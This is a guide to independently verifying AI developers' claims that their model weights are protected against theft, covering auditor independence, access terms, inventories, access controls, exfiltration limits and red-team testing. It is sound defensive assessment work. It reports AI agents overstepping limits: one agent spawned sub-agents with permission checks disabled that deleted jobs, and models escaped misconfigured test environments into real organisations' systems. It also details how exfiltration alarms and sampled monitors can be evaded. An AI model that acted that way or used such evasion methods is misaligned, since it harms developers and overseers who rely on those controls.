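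Mitch and colleagues sketched a government regime for high-risk AI developers that would combine specific measures, required outcomes and requirements matched to risk. Inspectors would visit, and the government would run its own penetration tests. They expected this regime to achieve the most security but also to burden companies most. They also outlined an industry-run certificate, which would be cheaper and might benefit from the companies' technical knowledge, but its standards might be weaker because companies could decline to join. An assessor who is given an industry-written standard should therefore compare it with RAND's list and ask whoever wrote it to justify anything missing.

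A mixture also suits a single assessment. The goal can be the claim itself, which names an attacker and a maximum chance of theft, as in the earlier example of ten professionals with $1 million. The assessor can then use RAND's 2026 list to organise the checks. A developer that has replaced one of the listed controls should have to show that the replacement works at least as well against the same vectors. The code of practice similarly recognises other methods that achieve equal or better security. The assessor should report the results for each vector, since an overall percentage would hide a cluster of failures.

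Checking the list and testing the goal will sometimes lead to different conclusions. A developer that has all 262 controls still fails if the testers copy the weights, because the claim was about theft. It is harder to judge a developer that lacks 20 controls but keeps the testers out. One failed break-in is limited evidence, since another team might have tried a different route. Before accepting the claim, the assessor should find out which vectors the 20 missing controls were supposed to block and test those directly.

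## Choosing the assessor and agreeing on access

Most of the evidence about a developer's claim that it can resist theft is inside its own systems, and the developer usually decides who may look at it. An assessor with a suitable standard can still reach a weak verdict if its team lacks the skill to attack a network, depends on the developer's money or never sees the servers that hold the weights. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies, but mainly to study how models behave.

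### Four kinds of assessor

| Assessor | Skill | Independence | Legal power | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security firm | Strongest on networks, accounts and buildings | The client pays, and the firm may want repeat business | None beyond the contract | Set by the contract, often very limited |
| Accounting firm | Strong on records and procedures; needs outside technical help | Professional rules apply, but the client usually chooses and pays | None beyond the contract | Usually a restricted report for the client and its customers |
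| Nonprofit evaluator | Strong on AI models, less experienced with company networks | May work unpaid, but needs the developer's goodwill to get access | None beyond the contract | Negotiated each time |
| Government institute | Strong on models, and may have secret intelligence about attackers | No commercial stake, though governments have political interests | Varies; often only voluntary agreements | Limited by official secrecy and by promises to developers |

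A security firm has the most relevant skills for assessing a claim about protection against theft, but government institutes have more experience of testing models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British security think tank RUSI. AISI's American counterpart set up voluntary testing agreements with developers.

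No single organisation is strong in every column, so Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the scope and conclusions and bring in specialists where needed. If the developer has hired security testers under a separate contract, the lead auditor should see their findings too. For a theft claim, a sensible team would include a security firm to carry out the attacks and a lead auditor who has no other business with the developer. A government body could advise the team on what criminal groups can currently do.

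The developer's reason for hiring an outsider also matters. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, said developers may want an outsider to confirm their own findings, test those findings with different methods, or add expertise or staff they lack. A specialist hired to fill a gap in the security team may do useful work without verifying any claim. Confirmation can also be superficial if it relies on documents, which the Forum acknowledges reveal more about a system's intended design than about how it performs under stress.

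### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 differ mainly in what auditors can inspect and what they must take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Taken on trust | Could auditors rule out deception? | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API; a few internal documents; some key staff | Most of what the company states | No | Already |
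| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' internals; security documents, sample logs, past incidents and records of computing use; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | No, though they could find carelessness and selective reporting | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff and internal messages about safety and security | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Mostly, but not the most sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
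| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks | Yes, for any deception large enough to matter | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

These descriptions are mostly about models, so an assessor checking a claim about theft has to adapt them. An assessor who only uses a model through an API learns almost nothing about whether a gang could copy its weights. A more useful form of partial access would be permission to read the settings and access logs of every system that stores the weights, but not the weights themselves.

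Testing a claim about security against non-state attackers requires at least AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors can find glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but they accept most of what the company tells them. They would probably miss a copy of the weights that an engineer had left on a spare server, because it would not appear in any document. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can detect negligence, basic security failures and differences between policy and practice, which criminals often exploit.

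An ordinary AAL-2 audit relies on samples, as a SOC 2 audit does. If 40 systems hold copies of the weights and one is badly protected, an assessor who checks ten at random has a 75 per cent chance of missing it. To verify a claim about theft of the weights, the assessor should therefore check every system known to hold them and search storage and network records for others.

AAL-2 auditors also assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. This weakness is tolerable when the claim concerns criminals, because they could still find a badly protected server that the developer hid from the assessor. A manager facing a launch deadline might still be tempted to hide one, so the assessor should state the assumption in the report. Records of computing use are a partial check because they may reveal a cluster that the developer left off its list.

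Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible when they proposed the scale. AAL-3 would require automated monitoring to detect important changes, and the field has not agreed on which changes should trigger a new review. It would also require a body to inspect the auditors' work and a source of payment other than the developer. AAL-4 would require reliable ways to prove what the company's hardware is doing, and probably help from governments. Some of the tools exist only as prototypes. Anthropic and AISI had tested one system for protecting both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models outside normal operation.

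The estimates of early and late 2027 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. The agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026 still fell well short of AAL-3, which requires authority to examine any system and interview anyone relevant.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two higher levels several million dollars a year. An AAL-2 audit would therefore cost about as much as the criminal group RAND describes could spend on a single theft. A leading developer can easily afford that, but the assessor may come to depend on the income.

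A fee that does not depend on the result is necessary but not sufficient, because an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. In other professions, a client often counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm that earned $1 million from one AAL-2 audit would need total fees of $10 million to keep that client at 10 per cent, or about $6.7 million to keep it at 15. Small specialist firms might struggle to meet either limit, and there are few frontier developers they could take on as additional clients. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher threshold.

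An assessor's other business with the developer can create a larger conflict of interest than the audit fee. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture may still do the job honestly, but it has a wider commercial relationship to protect if it finds something embarrassing.

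A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. RBC-Ukraine, relaying Reuters, reported more than 200 signatories for what appears to be the same letter. The signatories also demanded broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies.

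Working without pay removes only part of the pressure on an assessor. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for future access. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgement about which redactions to contest. A security assessor could reduce this pressure by getting the developer to commit to several years of access, whatever the first report concludes.

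Individual team members can have conflicts of interest too. Many AI experts own shares in the companies they might assess, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the developer and require everyone else to disclose theirs. They also want a waiting period before people move between a developer and its auditor. For a theft claim, the assessor should also ask whether the security firm sold or installed any of the defences it will be testing.

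### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of that month, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to outside assessments. The accord is voluntary and, according to RBC-Ukraine, gives no clear instructions for carrying out the assessments. OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November.

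| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, through Faculty | Anthropic | Training, and how the company builds and deploys models | Not named as a subject |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Not covered |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, was still under discussion | Not covered |
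| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Not covered |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Not covered |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as an evaluation of "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems", where alignment means whether a model does what its developer intends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives its team of six four months to answer four questions, all about models subverting their controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out six weeks of on-site work. METR's planned assessment of monitoring is probably the most relevant to theft, because a monitor that watches AI agents might also detect an intruder who had taken control of one. But a good result would not show that a criminal group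 would fail to copy the weights.

Goodfire's role seems closer to technical support than to verification. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compared the arrangement to contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The accord might lead to a review of defences against theft. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", but a developer could decide whether to count its protection of the weights among those controls. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only procedures. Someone who wants to test a developer's claim about its defences against theft will therefore need a separate agreement.

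The embedded evaluations are still useful as examples of what developers will accept. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scopes and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. That is fair, because employees do not normally need approval to speak to most of their colleagues.

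### Terms to settle before work starts

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had tested a similar arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher. CNA reported that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI-supplied devices that never left the premises. The access was unusually deep for a three-week exercise, so an assessor should not infer an assurance level from the duration or the access alone.

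OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every problem affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but they had not verified the fixes. The researchers accepted these terms for a pilot and expected more openness in future. If a test of a theft claim ended this way, readers would not know what the summary left out or whether the defences now worked.

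A security assessor should settle at least seven terms in writing before seeing any evidence:

| Term | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every system that holds a usable copy of the weights, including research versions, backups and copies in customers' data centres; the assessor may widen the scope if the evidence leads elsewhere |
| Systems and code | Read access to settings, logs and the code that controls access; a written reason for each refusal |
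| Staff interviews | The assessor chooses whom to interview, and any employee may approach the team in private |
| Payment | A fee that does not depend on the result, with public disclosure of any other business between the two |
| Right to publish | The developer may correct facts and gets a fixed period for repairs, but cannot block the conclusion |
| Redactions | Only for trade secrets or details that would help an attacker; the report marks each one and explains its effect on the conclusion |
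| Retesting | The assessor repeats every failed test after the repair and reports which repairs it checked |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company denies access without adequate justification, and that independent mediators settle disputes quickly. If a developer refuses to show the access logs for one of its clusters, for example, the assessor should either treat that cluster as unprotected in its verdict or state that the verdict does not cover it.

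Staff interviews matter a great deal for a claim about protection against theft, because an engineer may know about a shared password or a forgotten copy that isn't in any record. Apollo Research may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could easily discourage an employee with bad news. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other people.

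Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable for security work, where an assessor can often check an employee's statement against a log.

Developers and evaluators have agreed on very different terms for publication. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. RBC-Ukraine reported that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve its new evaluators' reports but lets the evaluators decide the methods and final conclusions. It also reported that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, although the researchers said their main conclusions remained.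 Tone can matter when the central phrase is "highly protected", so the developer's comments should appear separately, under its own name.

The terms for Apollo are better in this respect. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can also publicly describe the limits of its access. However, OpenAI can restrict the evidence that Apollo publishes, so outsiders may be unable to check Apollo's reasoning.

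The assessor should also keep the right to publish if the developer withdraws. METR offered companies a "silent exit option" for its risk report pilot. If a security assessor let developers leave without public notice, a company could stop the test as soon as it went badly, and the published results would make the industry look safer than it is.

Assessors need enough time to use their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were sometimes wrong or overconfident. An assessor who expects millions of log entries should negotiate enough time and computing power to analyse them, and have a person check any finding that could change the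 verdict.

### The assessor as a security risk

Every person who enters a developer's systems to test them gives a thief another possible way in. RUSI's report, which had financial support from Google, drew on 39 experts and three workshops. Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks that come with outside evaluation:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
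- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromise of passwords or other credentials
- access that continues after the evaluation ends

The report is about people who evaluate models, but most of these risks also apply to a security assessor. The assessor's notes add another risk, because they may list the exact weaknesses that a criminal group would need. A gang that could not break into the developer might instead attack a small testing firm with weaker defences. Before work begins, the developer should therefore check the assessor's security against the kind of attacker described in the claim.

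Hurel and colleagues recommend giving each person the least access that the work requires, for a limited time, and planning on the assumption that an attacker will get in somewhere. An assessor checking a claim about weight theft can usually leave the weights encrypted and inspect the controls around them. The assessor's team can also keep its notes on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did with their devices. But a developer who supplies the computers may be able to see which files the team opens and prepare for the next test. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer cannot observe, so the two sides may need a separate machine that neither controls alone.

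Developers also worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. One solution, used in company takeovers, is a "clean team", whose members may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it. Developers can limit who sees a document in this way, so the worry is a poor reason to withhold it from all the evaluators.

Outside testers can also cause harm by mistake. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models had reached the public internet because third-party testing environments were misconfigured. Some of Anthropic's models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The tests were meant to measure the models' hacking ability, not the developers' defences, but a security firm that uses AI agents to look for a route to the weights could make the same mistake.

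Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and monitor it in real time so that they can stop a run (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models while it introduced these measures, so an assessor should allow time for a similar interruption. The assessment should also cover the accounts created for it. The developer should include them in its list of everyone who can reach the weights, and the assessor should confirm that they no longer work once the assessment is finished.

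## Checking that the defences exist and operate

Once the terms are settled, the assessor can check whether the defences the developer describes exist and work. This inspection should come before any live attack, because testers with only a few weeks to break in need to know where the weights are and what protects them. It has five steps: list every copy of the weights, list everyone and everything that can read them, trace each route by which they could leave, compare the design documents with the live settings, and read several months of logs.

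### Design, installation and operation

The assessor should judge the design, installation and operation of each control separately. A control is well designed if it would hinder the attack when working as described. It is installed if it runs on every system it is supposed to cover. The finding about operation is whether it kept working throughout the period under review. Documents can support a finding about design and live settings can support one about installation, but a finding about operation needs records from the whole period.

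Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard requires plans for audits of the security programme's design and implementation, but does not mention operation separately. The company's SOC 2 Type 2 report covers operation within its scope.

An assessor who reads only a safeguard's design can miss that it is switched off. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company ran all traffic from its human-feedback vendors without its blocking biology classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the log showed no sign of a problem. These classifiers protect against misuse rather than theft, but a developer could switch off an alarm on a weight server in the same way.

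### Every copy of the weights

The developer should hand over its list of copies of the model weights, and the assessor should look for copies missing from it. A checklist from RAND recommends a central inventory of production models, meaning those in regular service. That inventory is too narrow for a claim about theft, because some of the most valuable weights belong to models that customers cannot use yet. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* reported that the company had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

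The inventory should identify weights by file, not by product name. The public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ in the classifiers around them, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have the restricted model.

Each model usually exists in many forms. Training software saves the weights at intervals, engineers make compressed versions that are cheaper to run, other teams adapt the model for specific tasks, and backups add more copies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic sorted its models into eight categories and listed where each one runs, including three outside cloud services and two classified government clouds. The list is a good starting point, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of copies.

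To find unlisted copies, the assessor can search storage for very large files, review compute usage records and check cloud bills for unexplained terabytes. Comparing hashes, or digital fingerprints, will identify exact duplicates but not compressed or adapted copies, because their hashes differ. The search should include systems unrelated to research. In March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files at public web addresses, in a cache linked to its website's content management system.

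The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many copies are missing from both. Suppose the developer lists 40 copies and the assessor's own search finds 30, including 27 on the developer's list. Together they have found 43. If each search misses copies independently, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 27, or about 44, so both have probably missed one or two copies. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same kind of copy, such as one on a disconnected disk.

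### Everyone and everything with access

The assessor next needs a list of every account that can read each copy of the weights. An engineer may have access through a group that nobody associates with the weights, so the list should be based on each account's actual permissions, not on job titles. It should also include people who could give themselves access, such as administrators of the login system and anyone who controls the encryption keys.

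The list should also include programs, because the software that trains models, answers customers and makes backups has to read the weights, usually with no person involved. AI agents may also have access. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access", which increased the risk of exposing sensitive data.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring these agents and learned about them from the damage. If the agent had copied files instead, Anthropic might not have found out.

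Anthropic's main control on staff access is two-party authorisation. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. Requiring a second person's approval hinders a gang that has stolen one employee's account or bribed one employee.

To check that access to the model weights is approved as required, the assessor should take the storage system's record of every read and look for the matching approval. Starting from the approvals would turn up only the reads that followed the rule. The assessor should also ask which programs and emergency accounts are exempt from approval.

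Two-party authorisation can look sound even if colleagues approve every request. Anthropic noticed a similar problem among employees who review commands proposed by its coding agents. Their reviews appeared unreliable at catching harmful commands with even simple disguises, probably because almost every command was harmless. If a second approver accepted 400 requests for access to the model weights in a year, refused none and spent a few seconds on each, their approval added very little protection.

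Anthropic withheld some text about this control from its February and April 2026 risk reports, citing public safety in February and intellectual property in April. The assessor should ask to read both passages.

### Every route out

For each machine that can read the weights, the assessor should list everywhere that machine can send data, including removable disks, backup sites, staff laptops, suppliers' monitoring tools, partners' clouds and the public internet. The route that can carry the most data may be an approved one, because a developer that delivers a new model to a cloud partner has to send the whole weights file.

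Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. It considers this control more unusual than its others. The limit hinders exfiltration even by an intruder who has got past most of the other defences. To set it, Anthropic first had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which was useful in itself. The company describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" but does not give the speed limit, so the rates below are examples.

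| Situation | Combined speed | Data to move | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route, 1 MB per second | 1 MB per second | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| One route, 100 MB per second | 100 MB per second | 1 terabyte | 2.8 hours |
| Ten routes, 1 MB per second each | 10 MB per second | 1 terabyte | 28 hours |
| One route, weights compressed to a quarter | 1 MB per second | 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days |
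| Ten routes, weights compressed to a quarter | 10 MB per second | 250 gigabytes | 7 hours |

Even if the developer limits the total flow to 1 MB per second, an attacker can copy out one terabyte in 11.6 days, which is short for a criminal group that can spend several months on a theft. The developer would have to lower the limit to about 0.06 MB per second to make the copying take six months. The 1 MB per second limit therefore mainly gives the security team time to react.

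Suppose a thief is copying a one-terabyte file. An alarm goes off once 10 gigabytes have left, and the team needs another 13 hours to read it and cut the connection. At 1 MB per second, the thief would get about 57 gigabytes, or 6 per cent of the file. At 100 MB per second, the alarm would go off after 100 seconds, but the thief would have the whole file more than ten hours before the team cut the connection.

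A thief could also stay below the alarm's threshold by taking the data slowly. If the alarm counts each day separately, someone who took 9 gigabytes a day would have the terabyte in about 111 days without setting it off. The assessor should check that the system also adds up transfers over weeks and months.

The table shows why the assessor has to ask whether the limit applies to each machine or to all of them together. If each machine has its own limit, a thief who controls ten machines can split the file and move it ten times as fast. A thief can also save time by compressing the weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4. The thief would have to do this inside the developer's network, where it might attract attention, unless the developer already keeps a compressed version there. The calculation should therefore use the smallest usable copy in the inventory.

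The model's answers to customers also have to leave. At roughly four bytes per token, a service that produces 250,000 tokens a second sends out 1 MB per second, so a busy service could not work under a total limit that low. The assessor should find out how the developer separates this traffic from all other traffic, and whether an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in it.

To check that the limit is installed, the assessor can read the setting on each route and send a large file of random numbers through that route. The transfer should slow down and set off the alarm. A developer might pass this test on its main connection but fail it on a backup line added later.

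Anthropic may eventually cut some weights off from outside networks. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much they reduced productivity, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had not focused on the accompanying physical security. An assessor should treat every copy of the weights as connected until the developer shows otherwise.

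### Comparing the documents with the live settings

The assessor should choose rules from the design documents, such as "this server cannot reach the internet", and watch an employee bring up the current setting for each one. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that its sandboxes, the closed environments where it runs models during training and testing, might sometimes be misconfigured in ways that would let a capable attacker escape.

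Some of this comparison can be automatic. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes tests that run when engineers change the company's infrastructure code. If two machines should be unable to exchange traffic, for example, a test checks that they can't. A full history of these tests, including failures, is better evidence than a network diagram, but it covers only the rules that somebody wrote a test for.

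Anthropic's control over software on staff devices suits the comparison well. Laptops run only programs on an approved list, and a second system watches for suspicious behaviour. This hinders criminals who trick an employee into opening an infected file, although Anthropic claims only that it stops "less sophisticated malware". The assessor should collect the settings from the laptops themselves and try to run a harmless unapproved program on several of them. A figure such as 99 per cent coverage can mislead, because in a company with 5,000 laptops the remaining 50 might belong to the researchers who work with the model weights.

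Even a complete list of approved programs can fail to stop an attacker, because some of those programs, such as coding agents, exist to run other code. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that most of its users let its coding agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. A criminal who slipped instructions to such an agent would not need to install anything.

Change management makes it harder for someone to weaken the other controls unnoticed. For the code that runs its security systems, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on each change and a named team responsible for the critical parts. These requirements hinder a gang that has taken over a programmer's account or compromised a supplier and wants to raise the limit on outgoing data. The assessor should collect every change to that limit over the assessment period and match each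 one to a review by the responsible team. The assessor should also check that the limit in force matches the reviewed code, because an administrator may have changed it directly in the cloud provider's control panel during an emergency.

Reviews may also be less independent than they look. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for security flaws, and people review shared code. If those people rely heavily on the automatic check, a flaw that Claude tends to overlook when writing code could also get through review. Anthropic's review process also covers only some of its research code.

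Anthropic's 2026 risk reports list ten notable controls, including the limit on outgoing data, two-party authorisation and the approved software list. The assessor can check the other seven in much the same way.

| Control | Attack it hinders | Evidence to ask for | How it can look sound and fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | Fake login pages that collect passwords | Login records showing no weaker method | The help desk resets an account over the phone |
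| Approved devices only | Logins from a thief's own computer | A refused login from an unapproved laptop | The thief controls an approved laptop |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Copying weights to an outside account | A refused test copy from each cloud | The rule covers one cloud provider but not another |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Long use of a stolen login | Session lengths over several months | An hour at 100 MB per second is enough for 360 gigabytes |
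| Network segmentation | Moving from a weak system to a sensitive one | Refused test traffic between the two | A shared administration tool connects them |
| Central security monitoring | Intrusions that nobody notices | Test alarms and response times | A new cluster never sends its logs |
| Approved network locations only | Using stolen credentials from outside | A refused request from an outside address | The thief works from a machine inside the network |

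The list will need further updates. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added goals for the physical security of its data centres and for platform security, because it was building more of its own facilities. An assessor who checks only the ten controls might not visit the data centres.

### Reading months of logs

Before using the logs, the assessor has to establish that they are complete. One way is to look for events that certainly happened, such as the assessor's own logins or a known software update. The assessor should also check for missing days and find out who could delete or edit entries. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, so an assessor examining 2026 may have to combine records from several systems.

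A log without alarms might mean that nothing happened or that the alarm was off. Regular tests can distinguish the two. If the developer sends one harmless test signal a day, 180 days of logs should contain 180 test alarms, each with a response time. If the team responded to every one within an hour, the assessor could be about 95 per cent confident that the team misses that deadline less than 1.7 per cent of the time. This assumes that the tests resemble real attacks and that the staff do not know when to expect them.

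The developer should also say how much of its log it reviews. Anthropic applies one of its monitors to 0.2 per cent of a large category of internal AI traffic. At that rate, if the sampling were random, an intruder who left 100 traces would have an 82 per cent chance of escaping review. The monitor is meant to detect misbehaving models and is not the main defence against theft, but the same calculation applies to any log that staff only sample.

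Developers often give outsiders a total without saying what it covers. After Anthropic reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs, Rep. Casar's office published a letter asking which period, models and kinds of test the runs covered, and whether there had been other incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a search of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and that Anthropic did not find a January incident until August. That incident was not a theft of weights, but a thief copying data at 1 MB per second could remove about 18 terabytes in seven months, so records read that late mainly help establish what the developer has lost.

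### Checks that reveal little to the assessor

If a developer refuses to let sensitive records leave the building, it can still let the assessor read them under supervision on the developer's computer and take away only agreed notes. The assessor then has to trust that the screen shows the real system and that the files are complete. A staged display is harder, but not impossible, if the assessor chooses the records on the spot and watches an employee retrieve them from the live system.

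Signed configuration records can cover a longer period. Each day, a machine records its settings and adds a cryptographic signature, and the developer sends the assessor only a fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint does not reveal the settings, but if the developer later replaced the record, the new one would not match the fingerprint. If the record contains only the settings, identical settings give identical fingerprints, so the assessor can see when the settings changed and ask to read those records on site.

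This method assumes that each machine reports its settings accurately, but an intruder who controls a machine might forge the record. It also assumes that every relevant machine takes part, which again depends on the inventory. Finally, it assumes that a correct setting has the intended effect, which may not be true, for example if traffic can bypass the limit.

Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, and it now signs all its internal token traffic. Anthropic has found one harmless fault through these signatures. They help detect tampering with a model, but they cannot be used to detect a stolen copy running elsewhere.

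A developer can also let an assessor read passages that it removed from a public report. Anthropic gave METR a version of its *Sabotage Risk Report* that included five such passages (METR, 2026). Assessors given this kind of limited disclosure can still be critical. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Neither review inspected weight security. For a claim about theft, reading the withheld passages would help an assessor judge the design of the controls, but the assessor would need live settings and logs to establish that the controls were installed and had operated.

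## Testing the defences by attacking them

An inspection of settings and logs covers only the routes the assessor thought to check. In a live test, authorised attackers look for other routes, and the developer's security staff have to detect the attack and respond. The value of the result depends heavily on how closely these attackers resemble the thieves named in the claim. A failed attack is also weaker evidence of security than it may appear.

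### Five forms of live test

| Form | What the testers do | What it can show | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Run a program that compares systems with a list of known flaws | Missing updates and common configuration mistakes | Unknown flaws, stolen passwords and any system outside the scan |
| Penetration test | Try to break into a defined system, such as the software that controls access to the weights | Whether skilled people can exploit that system's weaknesses | Routes through other systems, staff or suppliers |
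| Bug bounty | Look for flaws in their own time, for a reward from the developer | Flaws that the usual testers missed | How many people looked, and how hard |
| Red team | Pursue a goal, such as copying a file, by any permitted route | Whether controls, staff and alarms work together | Routes the team did not try or could not use |
| Assumed break-in | Start inside, for example with an ordinary employee's account | How far an intruder could get before anyone noticed | How hard it is to get inside |

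A vulnerability scan is cheap and often finds problems. RAND cited data from early 2024 in which automated scans found known flaws or other security problems on about 40 per cent of websites. A developer whose weight servers fail a scan should fix the problems found before paying anyone to attack the servers by hand.

A penetration test goes deeper, but only within the limits agreed with the developer. According to RAND, the breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager, began on an employee's personal computer. The attacker got in through media software, using a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Few companies would have included that computer in a test, and testers allowed to attack only the company's servers could not have found that route.

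When a bug bounty produces no reports, it is hard to tell whether skilled people searched and found nothing or nobody searched. Someone who could sell a flaw for $500,000, the example price RAND gave for a flaw in the Chrome browser, also has little reason to report it for a $20,000 reward. Most participants can reach only the developer's public systems, so a bounty mainly tests the outer defences.

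In an assumed break-in, testers start with some access to the developer's systems, which saves the weeks they might otherwise spend trying to trick an employee into giving up a password. This suits a claim about theft of the weights because a gang will probably get some access eventually, and the claim depends on whether it can then steal the weights.

### From SL2's outside review to SL3's red team

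At SL2, RAND asks for a bug bounty, and for an accredited outside organisation to review and penetration-test a system before the developer considers it secure. RAND does not specify how long the test should last, how much the testers should know or where they should start, so a competent firm could meet the testing requirement with a short test of one system.

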